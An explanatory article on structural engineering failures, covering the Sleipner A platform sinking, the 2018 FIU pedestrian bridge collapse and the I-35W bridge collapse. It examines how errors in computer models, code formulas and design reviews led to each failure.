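The engineers then calculated how much shear the wall could resist, using a formula in the 1977 Norwegian concrete code, which drew on the American code of 1971. Concrete resists shear better under compression, which helps to hold cracks closed. The formula accounted for this effect, but Collins and colleagues found that it greatly overestimated the benefit. It predicted that the wall would fail at a head of 120 metres, almost twice the head at which the wall actually failed.

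Even if the program had calculated the shear correctly, the wall would have passed its check, because 120 metres is more than the 105 it needed. The wall would also have passed if the engineers had known its real strength but used only 53% of the shear, because they would have expected it to fail at about 65 ÷ 0.53, or 123 metres.

On these figures, the engineers would have had to correct both errors to discover that the wall was too weak. This calculation is rough. The design included extra steel a little lower down the same walls, which suggests the margin in the designers' own calculations was thinner than these heads imply.

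The extra steel was stirrups, bars 12 millimetres thick that run through a wall from one face to the other and hold it together when shear cracks it. In the bottom third of the tricell walls, the stirrups were 170 millimetres apart in both directions. The vertical spacing doubled to 340 millimetres near the middle of the wall's height, and the stirrups stopped just below the place where the wall broke.

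The other important piece of steel was a T-headed bar across each corner of the tricell, about a metre long, with a steel plate welded to each end to anchor it. It was meant to stop the water from forcing the corner apart, but it was too short, and the crack ran around its end and through the wall.

Wackers traced the bar's history to the 1970s, when the corners of the tricells cracked on another Condeep, Statfjord A. Norwegian Contractors responded by changing the shape of the tricells and adding steel bars bent like bicycle handlebars. The first drawings for Sleipner also had the bent bars, but the company then asked to use straight T-headed bars instead. They were easier to place, and the company had used about 80,000 of them on an earlier platform and had some left over. The engineering firm Dr. techn. Olav Olsen, which designed the reinforcement, checked and approved the T-headed bars.

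After the accident, the designers asked Collins and Vecchio, professors at the University of Toronto, how much difference the steel would have made. The professors ran 14 analyses and found that the T-headed bars added little strength until they were about 1.3 metres long, or about 0.8 metres if the wall also had stirrups. The wall could have resisted about 20 metres more head of water if the stirrups had continued higher or the bars had been about half a metre longer.

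Either change would have raised the wall's strength to around 85 metres, enough for the platform to survive deck mating. That is still well below the required 105 metres, so the platform would have gone to sea with a safety factor of about 1.2, and the weakness might never have been discovered.

Some engineers have since blamed part of the failure on the size effect, in which thick concrete members without stirrups fail at a lower shear stress than thin ones. The older code formulas came from tests on small specimens. In *Shear Behaviour of Thick Slabs*, Collins, Quach and Bentz (2020) tested slab strips 4 metres and 30 centimetres thick, and concluded that the 2014 American code could dangerously overestimate the strength of very thick members. According to *Size Effect on Shear Strength of Reinforced Concrete*, the American code now includes a formula for the effect.

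By one estimate, the size effect reduced the shear strength of the Sleipner wall by about 40%. That would lower the code's prediction from 120 metres to 72, explaining most of the gap and leaving little for the mistake about compression to explain. But 40% seems high, because the wall was only about half a metre thick, much closer to the thinner of the two Toronto specimens than to the thicker one. Both explanations could be partly right, but they can't each account for most of the gap. Either way, the code formula was unsafe for this wall.

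### What the investigators found

Statoil's investigators considered 24 other possible causes before they settled on the tricells. In October 1991 they announced three errors that had together caused the failure:

- The computer analysis gave forces that were too low, so the designers made the area too weak.
- The designers had not detailed the reinforcement in the corners of the tricells properly.
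- They had not designed the joint between the walls separately, and had simply given it the same shear reinforcement as the walls.

The investigators concluded that the design would have been wrong even if the forces had been correct, because the joint, like those in a steel truss, needed its own detailed analysis. They found no construction faults that could have caused the accident.

The wreckage was not worth recovering, so the investigators tested the explanation in other ways. SINTEF recalculated the forces with different software and got much higher shear than the original analysis. Norwegian Contractors then commissioned full-scale tests of eight sections in Borås, Sweden, which confirmed the cause. These tests were the most direct evidence because they didn't depend on a computer model.

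The Toronto professors used a nonlinear finite element analysis, which models how concrete behaves as it cracks. The designers' model had treated the concrete as elastic, which is standard for finding forces but does not show when a wall will break. The first run of the Toronto model predicted failure at a head of 62 metres, compared with the estimated 65, and a crack running around the ends of the T-headed bars. The professors already knew roughly what the answer should be, and they were working for Olav Olsen, which had an interest in showing that the building code was partly to blame. But their theory of how concrete behaves came from years of earlier laboratory tests, so they had not simply adjusted it to fit Sleipner.

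On the day of the sinking, Norwegian Contractors told Shell that the base it was building for Shell's Draugen platform had the same mistake. Shell stopped work on the base and ordered analyses from its own staff and outside experts. After about three months, these analyses agreed with the results of Norwegian Contractors' trials, and construction resumed. Sigbjørn Egeland, who managed the Draugen base for Shell, said that from then on the company had to test every important conclusion with independent experts.

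The sources differ on who made the error in the analysis. The museum's account of Draugen attributes it to Olav Olsen's use of the programs, but Wackers writes that Norwegian Contractors took responsibility for the Sleipner analysis and hired staff from Olav Olsen for its team. Lawyers may have influenced how much the public learned. Until the claims over the loss ended in 1996 or 1997, Statoil had to approve what engineers published, and SINTEF's reports stayed confidential. Lindberg records that Norwegian Contractors and its owner, Aker, eventually paid 340 million kroner to insurers and other parties, and that Aker paid the platform's owners another 45 million, without admitting liability.

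### Why the design reviews missed it

Collins and colleagues note that the project's expensive and very formal quality assurance procedures failed to detect the errors. Wackers interviewed the engineers and read the companies' internal reports to try to find out why.

Sleipner was the first Condeep for which Norwegian Contractors did the main computer analysis itself instead of using an outside firm. The company's engineers had used NASTRAN in ten large studies and estimated that they could do the work in half the time quoted in an outside offer. Oil prices had also fallen by almost half in 1986, and the whole industry was trying to cut costs. Statoil reduced the hours its staff spent reviewing the design and relied more on the contractor's quality system. It hired an independent checker, Veritec, which had analysed some of the earlier platforms, but Veritec reviewed only the documents that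 Statoil selected.

Veritec noticed that some of the elements had irregular shapes and warned that they could make the results inaccurate. The team had two consultants check all of them. The consultants proposed reshaping some, including elements in the domes on top of the cells, but the team left the ones in the tricells alone because its NASTRAN handbook said that results were generally good for skew angles up to 45 degrees, and the worst angle in the tricells was 26 degrees. An earlier platform had also used similar elements in its domes without trouble, and no rule prohibited them.

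The discussion was about whether the element shapes were acceptable. Nobody seems to have asked whether the calculated shear in the tricell walls matched the applied water pressure, which the team could have checked without any knowledge of skewed elements.

The engineers also used software to choose which parts of the structure to check by hand. It examined several thousand places under several hundred combinations of loads and listed the critical ones. The program had underestimated the shear at the ends of the tricell walls, and the formula had overestimated their strength, so these places never appeared on the list. The hand checks were meant to catch mistakes in the computer analysis, but they missed these because the engineers relied on that same analysis to choose where to look.

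Engineers had few chances to notice the problem at later stages. The printed report on the analysis showed only some of the results, and the rest went electronically to Olav Olsen's program, which calculated where the walls needed steel. Olav Olsen also produced fewer drawings to save money. One drawing showed all the bars that a tricell might contain, and a separate list gave the number at each level, which could be zero. Two of the firm's engineers recalled a proposal to put a minimum amount of steel at every level regardless of the program's results. The project rejected it because the steel would have added cost and weight and people trusted the analysis. If the minimum had included stirrups, the wall might have survived the test.

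Wackers concludes that there was "NO ERROR" in the design work as the engineers experienced it. He argues that they made reasonable judgements, that nobody pressured them to cut corners, and that their choices look like mistakes only because the platform sank. He quotes a professor of marine engineering who thought any second-year student with a slide rule would have seen that the results were wrong, and replies that this is easy to say once someone has pointed to the wall.

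His argument is convincing for the skewed elements, which the guidance available to the team suggested were safe. It is less convincing for the shear, because multiplying the pressure by half the span requires no knowledge of how the platform would later fail. Someone did have to think of checking that wall out of thousands of places, but the company had already learned from the cracks in Statfjord A that the corners of tricells were vulnerable. Statoil's own inquiry said that the internal controls should have revealed the errors, and criticised the project for making few independent evaluations of the computer results.

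### The replacement

Statoil had contracts to deliver gas to customers in continental Europe from 1 October 1993, and Collins and colleagues valued the lost production at perhaps $1 million a day. Finding and correcting every flaw in the analysis software would take too long, so the engineers decided to design the new base with the hand methods they had used for the first Condeeps, some 20 years earlier. By the time the new computer results were ready, the engineers had designed the whole structure by hand and the builders had finished most of it.

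The new base followed the same general layout but had thicker walls, improved tricell corners and much more reinforcement. The engineers also carried out full-scale tests before each new stage of loading, which Wackers thinks the project would never have paid for before the accident. Meanwhile, workers went on fitting out the deck on a temporary foundation on a small island. The builders joined the deck to the new base at the end of April 1993, and tugs began towing the platform out to sea on 7 June. It started producing gas on 24 August, two years and a day after the first base sank and in time for Statoil's October deadline.

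## Why did the Florida International University bridge collapse in 2018?

A half-built footbridge at Florida International University (FIU) in Miami fell onto an eight-lane road at 1:46 p.m. on 15 March 2018, while cars waited under it at a red light. One construction worker and five people in the cars died, and ten others were injured. The fullest account is *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

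The bridge broke where its last sloping member met the deck. The designers, FIGG Bridge Engineers, had underestimated the force on this joint by about half and overestimated the joint's strength. The same two errors were made at Sleipner, but nobody on that project seems to have had the correct force available. FIGG did, because one of its four computer models of the bridge gave a force at this joint about twice as large as the figure FIGG used.

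### A concrete truss with a single row of members

FIU wanted the bridge to be a landmark as well as a crossing, and its design criteria strongly favoured innovation. The main span was 174 feet (53 metres) long and weighed 950 tons. It was a truss, with the deck, almost 32 feet wide, as its bottom chord and a concrete canopy 15 feet above as its top chord. A single row of 12 concrete members, numbered from south to north, connected the deck and canopy along the centre line. A shorter second span was to cross a canal to the north.

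The finished bridge was meant to look as if cables held it up. Ten steel pipes would fan out from a 109-foot mast to reduce vibration, but they would carry none of the bridge's weight. The designers lined up the truss's diagonals with the pipes, so each diagonal had a different angle and length.

Engineers usually build trusses in steel, because some of the members have to resist tension and concrete is weak in tension, and they usually put a row of members along each side. The FIU bridge had a single row of concrete members. NTSB investigators found no other bridge like it, so FIGG had no similar structures to compare its results with. The single row also meant that if one member or joint failed, nothing else could carry its load. FIGG still classed the bridge as redundant, meaning that it could survive the loss of a member, and later defended this by pointing to the many steel rods and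 tendons inside the concrete. The investigators replied that these did not give the load another route to the ground. The mistake had little effect on the design forces, because the design code adds only 5% to them for a structure without redundancy.

The contractor, MCM, built the main span beside the road so it could install the span without a long closure. Workers cast the deck first and let it harden, then cast the 12 members on top, and finally the canopy. This left a cold joint, a surface between old and new concrete, at the top and bottom of every member. A cold joint can slide more easily than concrete cast in one piece.

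### How member 11 pushed on the deck

Member 11, the last diagonal at the north end, sloped down from the canopy at about 32 degrees and met the deck just in front of member 12, an upright at the end of the span. The nodal region where the two members joined the deck was above the north pier, so much of the span's weight passed to the pier through member 11.

Because the member sloped at 32 degrees, the force N along it had a northward part of N cos 32°, or 0.85N, and a downward part of N sin 32°, or 0.53N. The northward part was the shear, which acted to slide the foot of the member off the end of the deck. The downward part pressed the two concrete surfaces together, which helped them grip.

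American bridge engineers measure these forces in kips, or thousands of pounds. The whole span weighed 1,900 kips, so each pier carried about 950. At the north pier, some of that load came directly through the end of the deck. If two-thirds of the 950 came down member 11, the horizontal push was about 1,000 kips. The code requires designers to multiply a bridge's own weight by a load factor of 1.25, which raises the push to about 1,270. The two-thirds is a guess, but it gives an idea of what to expect from a computer analysis.

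### Four models and two answers

FIGG used two commercial programs, LARSA and LUSAS. It built two flat models in LARSA, one of the main span on the transporters that would carry it to the site and one of the finished bridge with both spans connected. In LUSAS, it built two three-dimensional models of the main span alone. One had the span resting freely on its two piers, as it was when it fell. The other had the north end fixed to the pier, with adjustments to imitate the finished bridge.

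The LARSA model of the finished bridge gave about 2,000 kips of shear at the foot of member 11, while the LUSAS models gave less than 1,000. FIGG designed each joint using the larger of the two LUSAS results and did not use the LARSA results for any joint. According to the NTSB, FIGG should have compared the forces from every stage of construction and designed each joint for the governing case, which for the member 11 joint came from the LARSA model of the finished bridge.

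The investigators could not find out why FIGG chose the lower figures. One of them, Daniel Walsh, used the phrase "for reasons unexplained" when he presented the findings, according to the trade magazine ENR (2019). FIGG engineer Manuel Feliciano gave a partial explanation in an interview that ENR quotes. He told investigators that the designers had relied on LUSAS for the joints because they thought it would represent the local area better, and that the LUSAS model had "all the PT bars and all the tendons", meaning the stretched steel that squeezes the concrete. The investigator did not press him further.

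FIGG may simply have preferred the more detailed model, which is a reasonable habit, but that doesn't explain why it accepted such a large disagreement. One model in each program was meant to represent the finished bridge, so their results should have been similar. Extra detail around the joint would also have made little difference, because the push from member 11 depends mainly on the weight of the span and the angle of the member. By the rough estimate above, a figure under 1,000 kips could be right only if member 11 carried no more than about half of the load on the north pier. Anyone who had made that estimate would have had a reason to doubt the LUSAS result.

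After the collapse, four engineers at the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) modelled the span as it stood on its piers, each using a different program. They calculated forces of 1,806 to 1,846 kips at the joint that failed, a difference of about 2%. FIGG's figure was about 850 kips, or 46%, too low. The firm's errors at the other heavily loaded joints were similar or larger.

| Joint | FHWA's four results (kips) | FIGG's shortfall |
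|---|---|---|
| Members 1 and 2 with the deck | 2,476–2,549 | 49% |
| Members 2 and 3 with the canopy | 2,570–2,660 | 43% |
| Members 10 and 11 with the canopy | 1,254–1,504 | 91% |
| Members 11 and 12 with the deck | 1,806–1,846 | 46% |

FHWA's figures include the force from the temporary steel rods inside member 11, which workers were tightening on the day of the collapse. If the two rods pushed on the joint with their full force of 280 kips each, they added about 475 kips of shear. That leaves about 1,360 kips from the load on the bridge, well over a third more than FIGG allowed for. The rods may explain some of the gap between the two sets of figures, but the joint was too weak even without their added force.

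It is also unclear why the LUSAS results were so low. One of FHWA's four models was a three-dimensional solid model like FIGG's, and it gave 1,816 kips, so this type of model can produce the right answer. At Sleipner, the engineers lost half the shear when they converted stresses into forces. Engineers using a solid model usually have to do the same conversion, so FIGG could have made a similar mistake. FIGG had documented its analysis of the span on its piers in so little detail that FHWA could not trace the error.

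The NTSB did not check whether the LARSA figure of 2,000 kips was accurate. Its investigators considered it sufficient that FIGG had a higher result and set it aside.

### How the designers overestimated the joint

The designers calculated the strength of the joint with the shear-friction formula in the national bridge code:

V = cA + μ(A<sub>s</sub>f + P).

V is the shear that the joint can resist. The first term, cA, is the bond between the two layers of concrete over their contact area A. FIGG sensibly set the bond strength c to zero, because a crack can destroy the bond. The rest of the resistance is friction. The steel bars that cross the joint hold the surfaces together with a force equal to the bars' area A<sub>s</sub> times their yield stress f, and the permanent load adds a clamping force P. The sum of these two forces is multiplied by the friction coefficient μ to give the resistance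 to sliding. FIGG used a coefficient of 1.0, which assumes that workers deliberately roughened the hardened concrete. The code then reduces the result by 10% for safety.

The error was in P, the clamping force. Designers multiply a bridge's weight by 1.25 when calculating demand, in case the bridge turns out heavier than planned. But weight also strengthens this joint by pressing it together, so the cautious assumption when calculating P is that the bridge might be lighter. FIGG used the increased weight for both calculations. FHWA strongly recommends a factor of 0.90 for the clamping force and considers 1.0 the highest justifiable value, although the code does not explicitly require 0.90 for this calculation.

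Suppose the steel supplies 300 kips and the bridge's weight presses on the joint with 700. The three factors then give:

- With 0.90, the capacity is 0.9 × (300 + 630), or 837 kips.
- With 1.0, it is 0.9 × (300 + 700), or 900 kips.
- With 1.25, it is 0.9 × (300 + 875), or about 1,058 kips.

With FIGG's factor, the joint's calculated strength is about 18% higher than with the neutral factor and 26% higher than with the cautious one. The first increase is below 25% because the factor multiplies only the clamping force, P, and not the steel's contribution. The NTSB puts the overestimate at about 25% in one passage, but elsewhere it puts FIGG's capacity about 20% above FHWA's, which used a factor of 1.0. The 20% figure fits the formula better. FIGG also counted the weight of pedestrians in the clamping force, although they would not always be on the bridge.

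The two mistakes together left the joint with far too little steel. FIGG provided eight bars between member 11 and the deck, with a total area of 4.8 square inches. FHWA calculated that the joint needed about 13 square inches more, for a total nearly four times what FIGG provided. Underestimating the demand was the larger mistake, since correcting the clamping force alone would have added far less steel.

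The same formula gives the force on the joint's steel from the bridge's own weight. With a friction coefficient of 1.0, every 100 kips in member 11 produced about 85 kips of push and 53 of friction, leaving 32 for the steel. The eight bars could supply 288 kips before yielding, so they would yield when member 11 carried about 900 kips. If two-thirds of the load on the pier came down member 11, it carried nearly 1,200 kips, and the joint also depended on any bond in the concrete and on bracing from member 12, which stood behind member 11.

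Other details weakened the joint further. The first crack passed above two of the eight bars because FIGG had not anchored them on both sides of the surface that slid. Four vertical pipe sleeves and a drain pipe ran through the concrete around member 12, and the break followed their edges. The south joint had an even worse calculated ratio of demand to capacity but survived. The block of concrete behind it was 42 inches wide instead of 24, which the formula does not account for.

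### The design review

At the time, Florida required an independent check of unusual bridges. The state's design manual described the check as an "independent verification of the design using different programs and independent processes", so the reviewers could not simply go through the designer's calculations. They also had to work for a firm that had no other part in the project and that the state had approved for complex concrete bridges.

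FIGG had planned to have another of its own offices do the review, and had not included an outside firm in its price. In June 2016, the Florida Department of Transportation (FDOT) told FIGG that this was not allowed. FIGG then asked for bids and received three: $110,000 from the engineering firm Louis Berger, and $85,000 and $63,000 from two others. On 10 August, Louis Berger pointed out that its price covered "a very thorough scope" and that a lower fee might mean less effort. The next day it agreed to do the job for $61,000, less than the lowest competing bid, and in seven weeks instead of ten. FIGG wrote in an email that the scope of work had not changed, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone revised it later.

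Louis Berger used a third finite element program, ADINA, so it met the requirement for different software. But its engineer modelled only the finished bridge as one structure. He did not analyse the construction stages, including the one in which the main span stood alone, or check the joints. He told investigators that he had suggested analysing the joints at the start, but that FIGG had not agreed to the time and money this would take. Bruce Landsberg, the vice chairman of the NTSB, called Louis Berger's excuse about money "both disingenuous and unconscionable" in a statement quoted by ENR.

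The review may have come closer to finding the error than this suggests. Its model calculated the forces in the members, and multiplying the force in member 11 by the cosine of 32 degrees would have given the shear at the member's foot. A sound model of the finished bridge should have produced a shear much nearer to 2,000 kips than 1,000. The reviewer could then have compared that figure with the shear in FIGG's design without modeling the joint separately.

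In September 2016 and February 2017, Louis Berger signed and sealed letters certifying that it had independently verified the plans and that they met state and federal requirements. Those requirements included checking the bridge during construction, but the state manual did not specifically tell reviewers to check every joint. The NTSB concluded that the collapse might not have happened if the manual had done so, and FDOT has since faced calls to change its rules.

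Louis Berger wasn't qualified for the work either. The state required a firm to have at least three engineers with five years' experience designing complex concrete bridges, and had turned down the company's application in 2013. But FDOT's website listed the firm as approved because of a clerical error, and the firm cited the website when it assured FIGG it was qualified. FIGG did not ask for the official approval letter, and FDOT did not check its own records when the certificates arrived. FDOT had also agreed to accept the nearly complete plans for the main structure without the review documents that were supposed to accompany them.

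FDOT's engineers reviewed the plans themselves but made no calculations. In June 2016 they warned FIGG that the design needed particular attention to shear between the members and the deck through every phase of construction. FIGG replied that the final design would check the stresses at each step. In September FDOT recommended adding angled blocks of concrete where the truss met the ends of the deck and canopy. FIGG decided that the blocks were unnecessary based on its analysis and that pedestrians might trip over them. The state's reviewers had identified the right part of the bridge from general experience, but they deferred to FIGG's calculations.

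### Three weeks of cracks

On 24 February 2018, workers heard a loud crack while removing the temporary supports under the span, which was carrying its own weight for the first time. They found a fracture where member 11 met the deck. Crews moved the span to the road two weeks later, before anyone had tried to repair the fracture.

On 10 March, transporters carried the span to its piers, supporting it some way in from the ends, so the ends hung free and member 11 was in tension. Two steel rods inside the member were meant to squeeze the concrete during the move. Once the span was in place, the crew loosened the rods as the plans required, and the cracks grew much larger. Some eventually became over half an inch wide, more than 40 times the 0.016 inches that engineers often accept in reinforced concrete. MCM photographed cracks 3 to 4 inches deep. Florida's specifications generally treat any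 crack deeper than half an inch as structural and require the engineer of record to evaluate it.

MCM sent FIGG photographs on 12 March and wrote that some of the cracks were rather large and of concern. FIGG's design manager answered the next morning, "We do not see this as a safety issue." He repeated this that afternoon, after what he described as further evaluation. FIGG's engineer of record left a similar message for FDOT.

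At Hartford, the engineers dismissed a sag twice as large as predicted. The evidence in Miami was clearer, since the cracks were visible, growing, and in a joint on which the whole span depended. The NTSB concluded that their rapid growth showed the structure was progressing towards failure. FIGG does not seem to have rechecked its conflicting models to see whether the joint was strong enough, although a joint that was too weak would crack in this way.

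### Tightening the rods

FIGG reasoned that the cracks had been smaller before the crew loosened the rods in member 11, so it decided to tighten the rods again, bringing each back to 280 kips in steps of about 50 kips.

The rods ran along the member, so they pushed the joint in the same direction as the load. Each extra kip of clamping force came with about 1.6 kips of sideways push. By the friction formula, tightening the rods helps only if the friction coefficient is above 1.6, and FIGG's design assumed 1.0. The same arithmetic suggests that loosening the rods should have helped the joint, yet the cracks grew. NTSB attributed this to the loss of clamping force, which reduced friction while the large push from the bridge's weight remained. The crew had also set the span down on new supports that day, with nothing directly under the centre line where the truss stood. FIGG's plan could reverse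 the loosening but not the change in supports.

Structural Technologies, the company that would tighten the rods, asked for the engineer of record to analyse the bridge before any more work was done. MCM replied that FIGG had already confirmed the cracks were not a safety concern, and asked for a crew as soon as possible.

The engineer of record inspected the cracks at about 8 a.m. on 15 March. At a meeting an hour later, he told FIU, FDOT, MCM and the inspection firm Bolton, Perez and Associates that there was no safety concern. According to Bolton, Perez's minutes, he also said the cracks looked more significant in person than in photographs. FIGG's minutes omit this comment. Bolton, Perez learned of the plan only at the meeting, when preparations were already under way. It asked for a written procedure and an independent review of the repairs. It received a verbal description, and the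 work went ahead without its specialist inspector.

FIGG did not seek a review because it thought tightening the rods would return the bridge to an earlier condition and so would not change the design. The NTSB considered the work a design change that needed an independent check and an engineer's seal. Tightening the rods could not restore the earlier condition because the span now had different supports, the cracks had grown, and the top of the joint had already shifted north.

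The joint failed just after the crew finished tightening the rods. Members 11 and 12 slid north, concrete burst from the end of the deck, and the span fell onto the road in less than two seconds.

Ran Cao, Sherif El-Tawil and Anil Kumar Agrawal simulated the collapse in detail and described the results in STRUCTURE magazine in 2020. In their model, higher rod forces made the joint slip faster. They thought the bridge would probably have failed even if nobody had adjusted the rods, but slowly, with widening cracks that would have given people time to act. Their model's match with the video is less impressive because they already knew how the bridge had fallen, but the model also reproduced the earlier pattern of cracks reasonably well.

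The road had five lanes open in one direction and one in the other. The contractor already had permission to close two westbound lanes whenever it needed to, and FDOT had closed the whole road for the move five days earlier. FDOT could have closed it again, and the NTSB found that FIGG, MCM, Bolton, Perez and FIU shared responsibility for not stopping work and getting the road closed. FIU had no professional engineers on its staff and relied on the firms it had hired. ENR reported Landsberg's view that every organisation had decided the bridge must be safe if the engineer of record thought it was.

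### FIGG's defence

FIGG blamed the contractor, MCM. It mainly argued that MCM had failed to roughen the hardened concrete under members 11 and 12, and that a rough surface would have given the joint enough grip to prevent the collapse. ENR reports that FIGG supported this with an elaborate analysis.

FIGG's calculations assumed a roughened surface, but the surface was not roughened. Florida's standard specifications required contractors to roughen hardened concrete before casting more on top of it, which gives FIGG's complaint some support. But FIGG's drawings specified a surface with quarter-inch ridges at some joints and left out that instruction at the joints between the truss and the deck. The NTSB also concluded that even with a roughened surface, the joint would have been too weak for the calculated demand and "could have failed".

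The word "could" leaves some room for FIGG's argument, since a joint that fails a code check does not always break. The simulation in STRUCTURE magazine is stronger evidence against it. The researchers began with a friction coefficient of 1.0, the value in FIGG's design, and the joint slipped. They then raised the coefficient to 1.4, which represents an extremely rough surface, and the joint still slipped. It held only when they modelled it as a single piece of concrete with no cold joint. They recommended shear keys, interlocking shapes in the concrete that stop one part from sliding past the other without relying on friction.

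FIGG also claimed that the move had overloaded the span. The transporters twisted it by as much as three-quarters of a degree, twice exceeding FIGG's limit of half a degree, and nobody measured the strain in the joint. However, measurements of the whole span showed almost the same shape before and after the move, and the first crack at the joint had appeared two weeks before the move.

The concrete and steel met their specifications in tests, and investigators found no significant errors in the size or position of the bars. Apart from the unroughened surface, MCM had built the joint much as FIGG drew it.

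## How do errors enter a computer model of a structure?

A program that solves its equations correctly can still give a wrong answer, because people choose the equations. They may leave out part of the structure, misjudge how the supports behave, put a load in the wrong place or skip a stage of construction. They may misdescribe the material, choose a type of analysis that cannot show buckling, or use a poor mesh. They can also misread the results of a sound analysis. Few of these mistakes produce an error message, and the calculated forces still balance in most cases.

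### A beam with two possible answers

A 10-metre beam that carries 20 kilonewtons on every metre carries 200 kilonewtons in total, and each of its two supports pushes up with 100. Engineers describe bending by its moment, which is force times distance, measured in kilonewton-metres (kNm).

Imagine cutting the beam at the middle and looking at the left half. The support pushes up with 100 kilonewtons at 5 metres from the cut, which gives a moment of 500 kNm. The load on that half is also 100 kilonewtons, acting on average 2.5 metres from the cut, and it takes off 250. That leaves 250 kNm. If the ends are pinned, so that they turn freely, the middle of the beam has to resist all of this. If the supports grip the ends, each end has a moment that bends the beam the opposite way, and the moment in the middle falls by the same amount. With load w per metre and length L,

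middle moment + end moment = wL²/8 = 250 kNm.

Stiffness determines how the 250 kNm divides between the ends and the middle of the beam. The load would turn a pinned end through an angle of wL³/24EI, and a pair of end moments M would turn it back by ML/2EI. A fixed end doesn't turn, so the two angles must be equal, which makes M equal to wL²/12, or 167 kNm, leaving 83 kNm at the middle. The pinned beam sags by 5wL⁴/384EI and the fixed one by wL⁴/384EI, a fifth as much.

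A program prints either answer without a warning. Both models have the same reactions and shear, so an engineer who checks that the reactions add up to 200 will find nothing wrong with either.

Suppose the designer of a concrete beam assumes fixed ends, but the builder provides pinned ones. The designer places the steel bars according to the calculated moments, with enough in the middle to resist 83 kNm. A factor of safety of 1.5 raises that capacity to 125 kNm. With pinned ends, the moment in the middle is actually 250 kNm, so the beam fails at half its intended load, perhaps as soon as workers remove the props.

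A steel beam usually has the same section along its whole length, so the designer sizes it for the larger moment, 167 kN·m at the ends. With the same safety factor it can resist 250 kN·m, which is exactly the moment in the pinned beam. That leaves no margin, but the beam may stand for years. The mistake can be detected from its sag. If the bending stiffness EI is 40,000 kN·m², a reasonable value for a beam of this size, it sags 65 millimetres instead of the predicted 13.

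The opposite mistake, modelling fixed supports as pinned, is usually less dangerous. A beam designed as pinned is strong enough in the middle to carry the whole 250 kNm. If the supports actually stop its ends from rotating, moments develop there that nobody designed for, but ductile steel can yield and shift the bending back to the middle. A brittle weld might break first, though, and the columns holding the beam also have to resist the unexpected moment.

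The sum of 250 gives the engineer a hand check. If the program prints 83 in the middle, the ends must have 167, and the engineer can look at the drawings for bolts or bars that could resist it. If the two figures don't add up to 250, the load, the units or the reading of the output is wrong. The check cannot show which support assumption is right, but the middle of the beam never needs to resist more than 250 as long as the supports only resist the turning of its ends.

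Real supports, like real joints, lie somewhere between, and an engineer can model each one as a spring that resists turning with a moment of k for each unit of angle. If r stands for kL/EI, the stiffness of the support compared with that of the beam, the end moment is

(wL²/12) × r/(r + 2).

| Support stiffness r | End moment (kNm) | Middle moment (kNm) | Sag compared with fixed ends |
|---|---|---|---|
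| 0 (pinned) | 0 | 250 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 33 | 217 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 83 | 167 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 125 | 125 | 2.0 |
| 18 | 150 | 100 | 1.4 |
| Rigid (fixed) | 167 | 83 | 1.0 |

An engineer who doesn't know r can design the middle for 250 and the ends for 167, which covers every row. This uses extra steel and works only if the two ends are alike. If one end is gripped and the other turns freely, the gripped end has to resist 250.

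A support can also respond differently to slow and fast changes. The I-35W highway bridge in Minneapolis, which collapsed in 2007, rested mostly on rollers meant to let it expand in warm weather. According to NTSB's *Collapse of I-35W Highway Bridge* (2008), measurements the year before suggested that the rollers moved with the seasons but resisted movement over shorter periods. The investigators therefore treated the rollers as fixed when they modelled the heat on the afternoon of the collapse. They found that the warming slightly reduced the stress where the bridge broke.

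### Parts left out: the I-35W bridge

The I-35W bridge carried eight lanes over the Mississippi on two steel trusses. It fell at about 6:05 p.m. on 1 August 2007, killing 13 people and injuring 145. At the joints of the trusses, flat steel sheets called gusset plates covered the ends of the members and connected them with rivets. The collapse began at one of these joints.

FHWA found that 24 of the plates were half an inch thick and should have been about an inch. The shear on them under the design loads was more than twice what the design rules allowed. Parts of the plates at the joint that failed were already past their yield stress under the weight of the original bridge alone.

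The designers, Sverdrup & Parcel, had correctly calculated the forces in the main trusses in the 1960s. FHWA's contractor confirmed this with a new model in which the members met at points, with no gusset plates. Sverdrup & Parcel also knew how to design gusset plates, since its calculations for those in the smaller trusses under the road were sound. For the main truss gusset plates, investigators found only unchecked preliminary calculations, which included the force passing from one length of the chord to the next but left out the shear from the diagonals. The NTSB concluded that the firm had never done the full calculation.

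Computer programs had a chance to expose the omission later, when Minnesota's engineers rated the bridge for traffic. The rating factor for each part is

(C − A₁D) ÷ A₂T,

where C is the part's capacity, D is the effect of the bridge's own weight, T is the effect of a standard truck, and A₁ and A₂ are safety factors. A part passes if the result is at least 1, and the whole bridge takes the rating of its weakest part.

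National guidance called for rating the members but gave no method for rating the connections. The two common programs, BARS and Virtis, left connections out, as did all the others the NTSB found in use, as many as 15. A bridge's rating is the lowest rating among its parts, so leaving a part out can never make the bridge look weaker. The state's 1995 rating put the weakest point in the approach spans at the south end, which were rated for 59.4 tons, or 1.65 times the weight of a standard 36-ton truck. FHWA found no record that anyone had rated the trusses.

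A rough calculation suggests that a rating of the gusset plates would have shown no spare capacity for traffic under the design rules, even on the day the bridge opened. In the most heavily loaded diagonal at the failed joint, the bridge's original weight produced 77% of the design load. If the plates could safely take only half the design load, C − D is 0.50 − 0.77, which is negative. The bridge stood for 40 years because the rules kept the allowed stress at or below 55% of yield.

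The output of such a program looks complete because it lists the members with their capacities and has no blank row for a plate that the programmers left out. Even after the collapse, when the NTSB asked the state to analyse the loads on the bridge on the day of the collapse, an analysis without the gusset plates indicated that the bridge should have carried those loads safely.

An omission can also make a structure look weaker than it is. The concrete road deck helped to stiffen the smaller trusses beneath it. When FHWA's contractor included the deck's stiffness in the model, the original design forces in those trusses were very cautious. When the contractor removed the deck, some of the forces rose slightly above the design values. Engineers often leave out helpful parts so that their estimates are cautious, but they need to know whether each omission makes the structure look weaker or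 stronger. At Hartford, the designers left out the braces but still counted on them when they calculated the strength of the bars.

### Loads and stages of construction

A modeler can also enter the correct total load but distribute it wrongly. If they put all 200 kilonewtons at the middle of the beam instead of spreading the load along its length, each support still carries 100 kilonewtons, but the moment in the middle of the pinned beam doubles to 500 kNm. Adding up the reactions, often the first check an engineer makes, will not show the mistake.

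When the I-35W bridge collapsed, a crew resurfacing the road had left sand, gravel and equipment near the south end of the main span, above the joint that failed. The sand and gravel weighed less than the old concrete the crew had removed. According to the NTSB, the materials, equipment and vehicles together added only about 3% to the bridge's weight but produced about 11% of the force in the critical diagonal, because they were concentrated in one place. The investigators thought the plates at the joint would not have been overloaded if the crew had spread the sand and gravel as planned, over an area 530 feet long and 24 feet wide.

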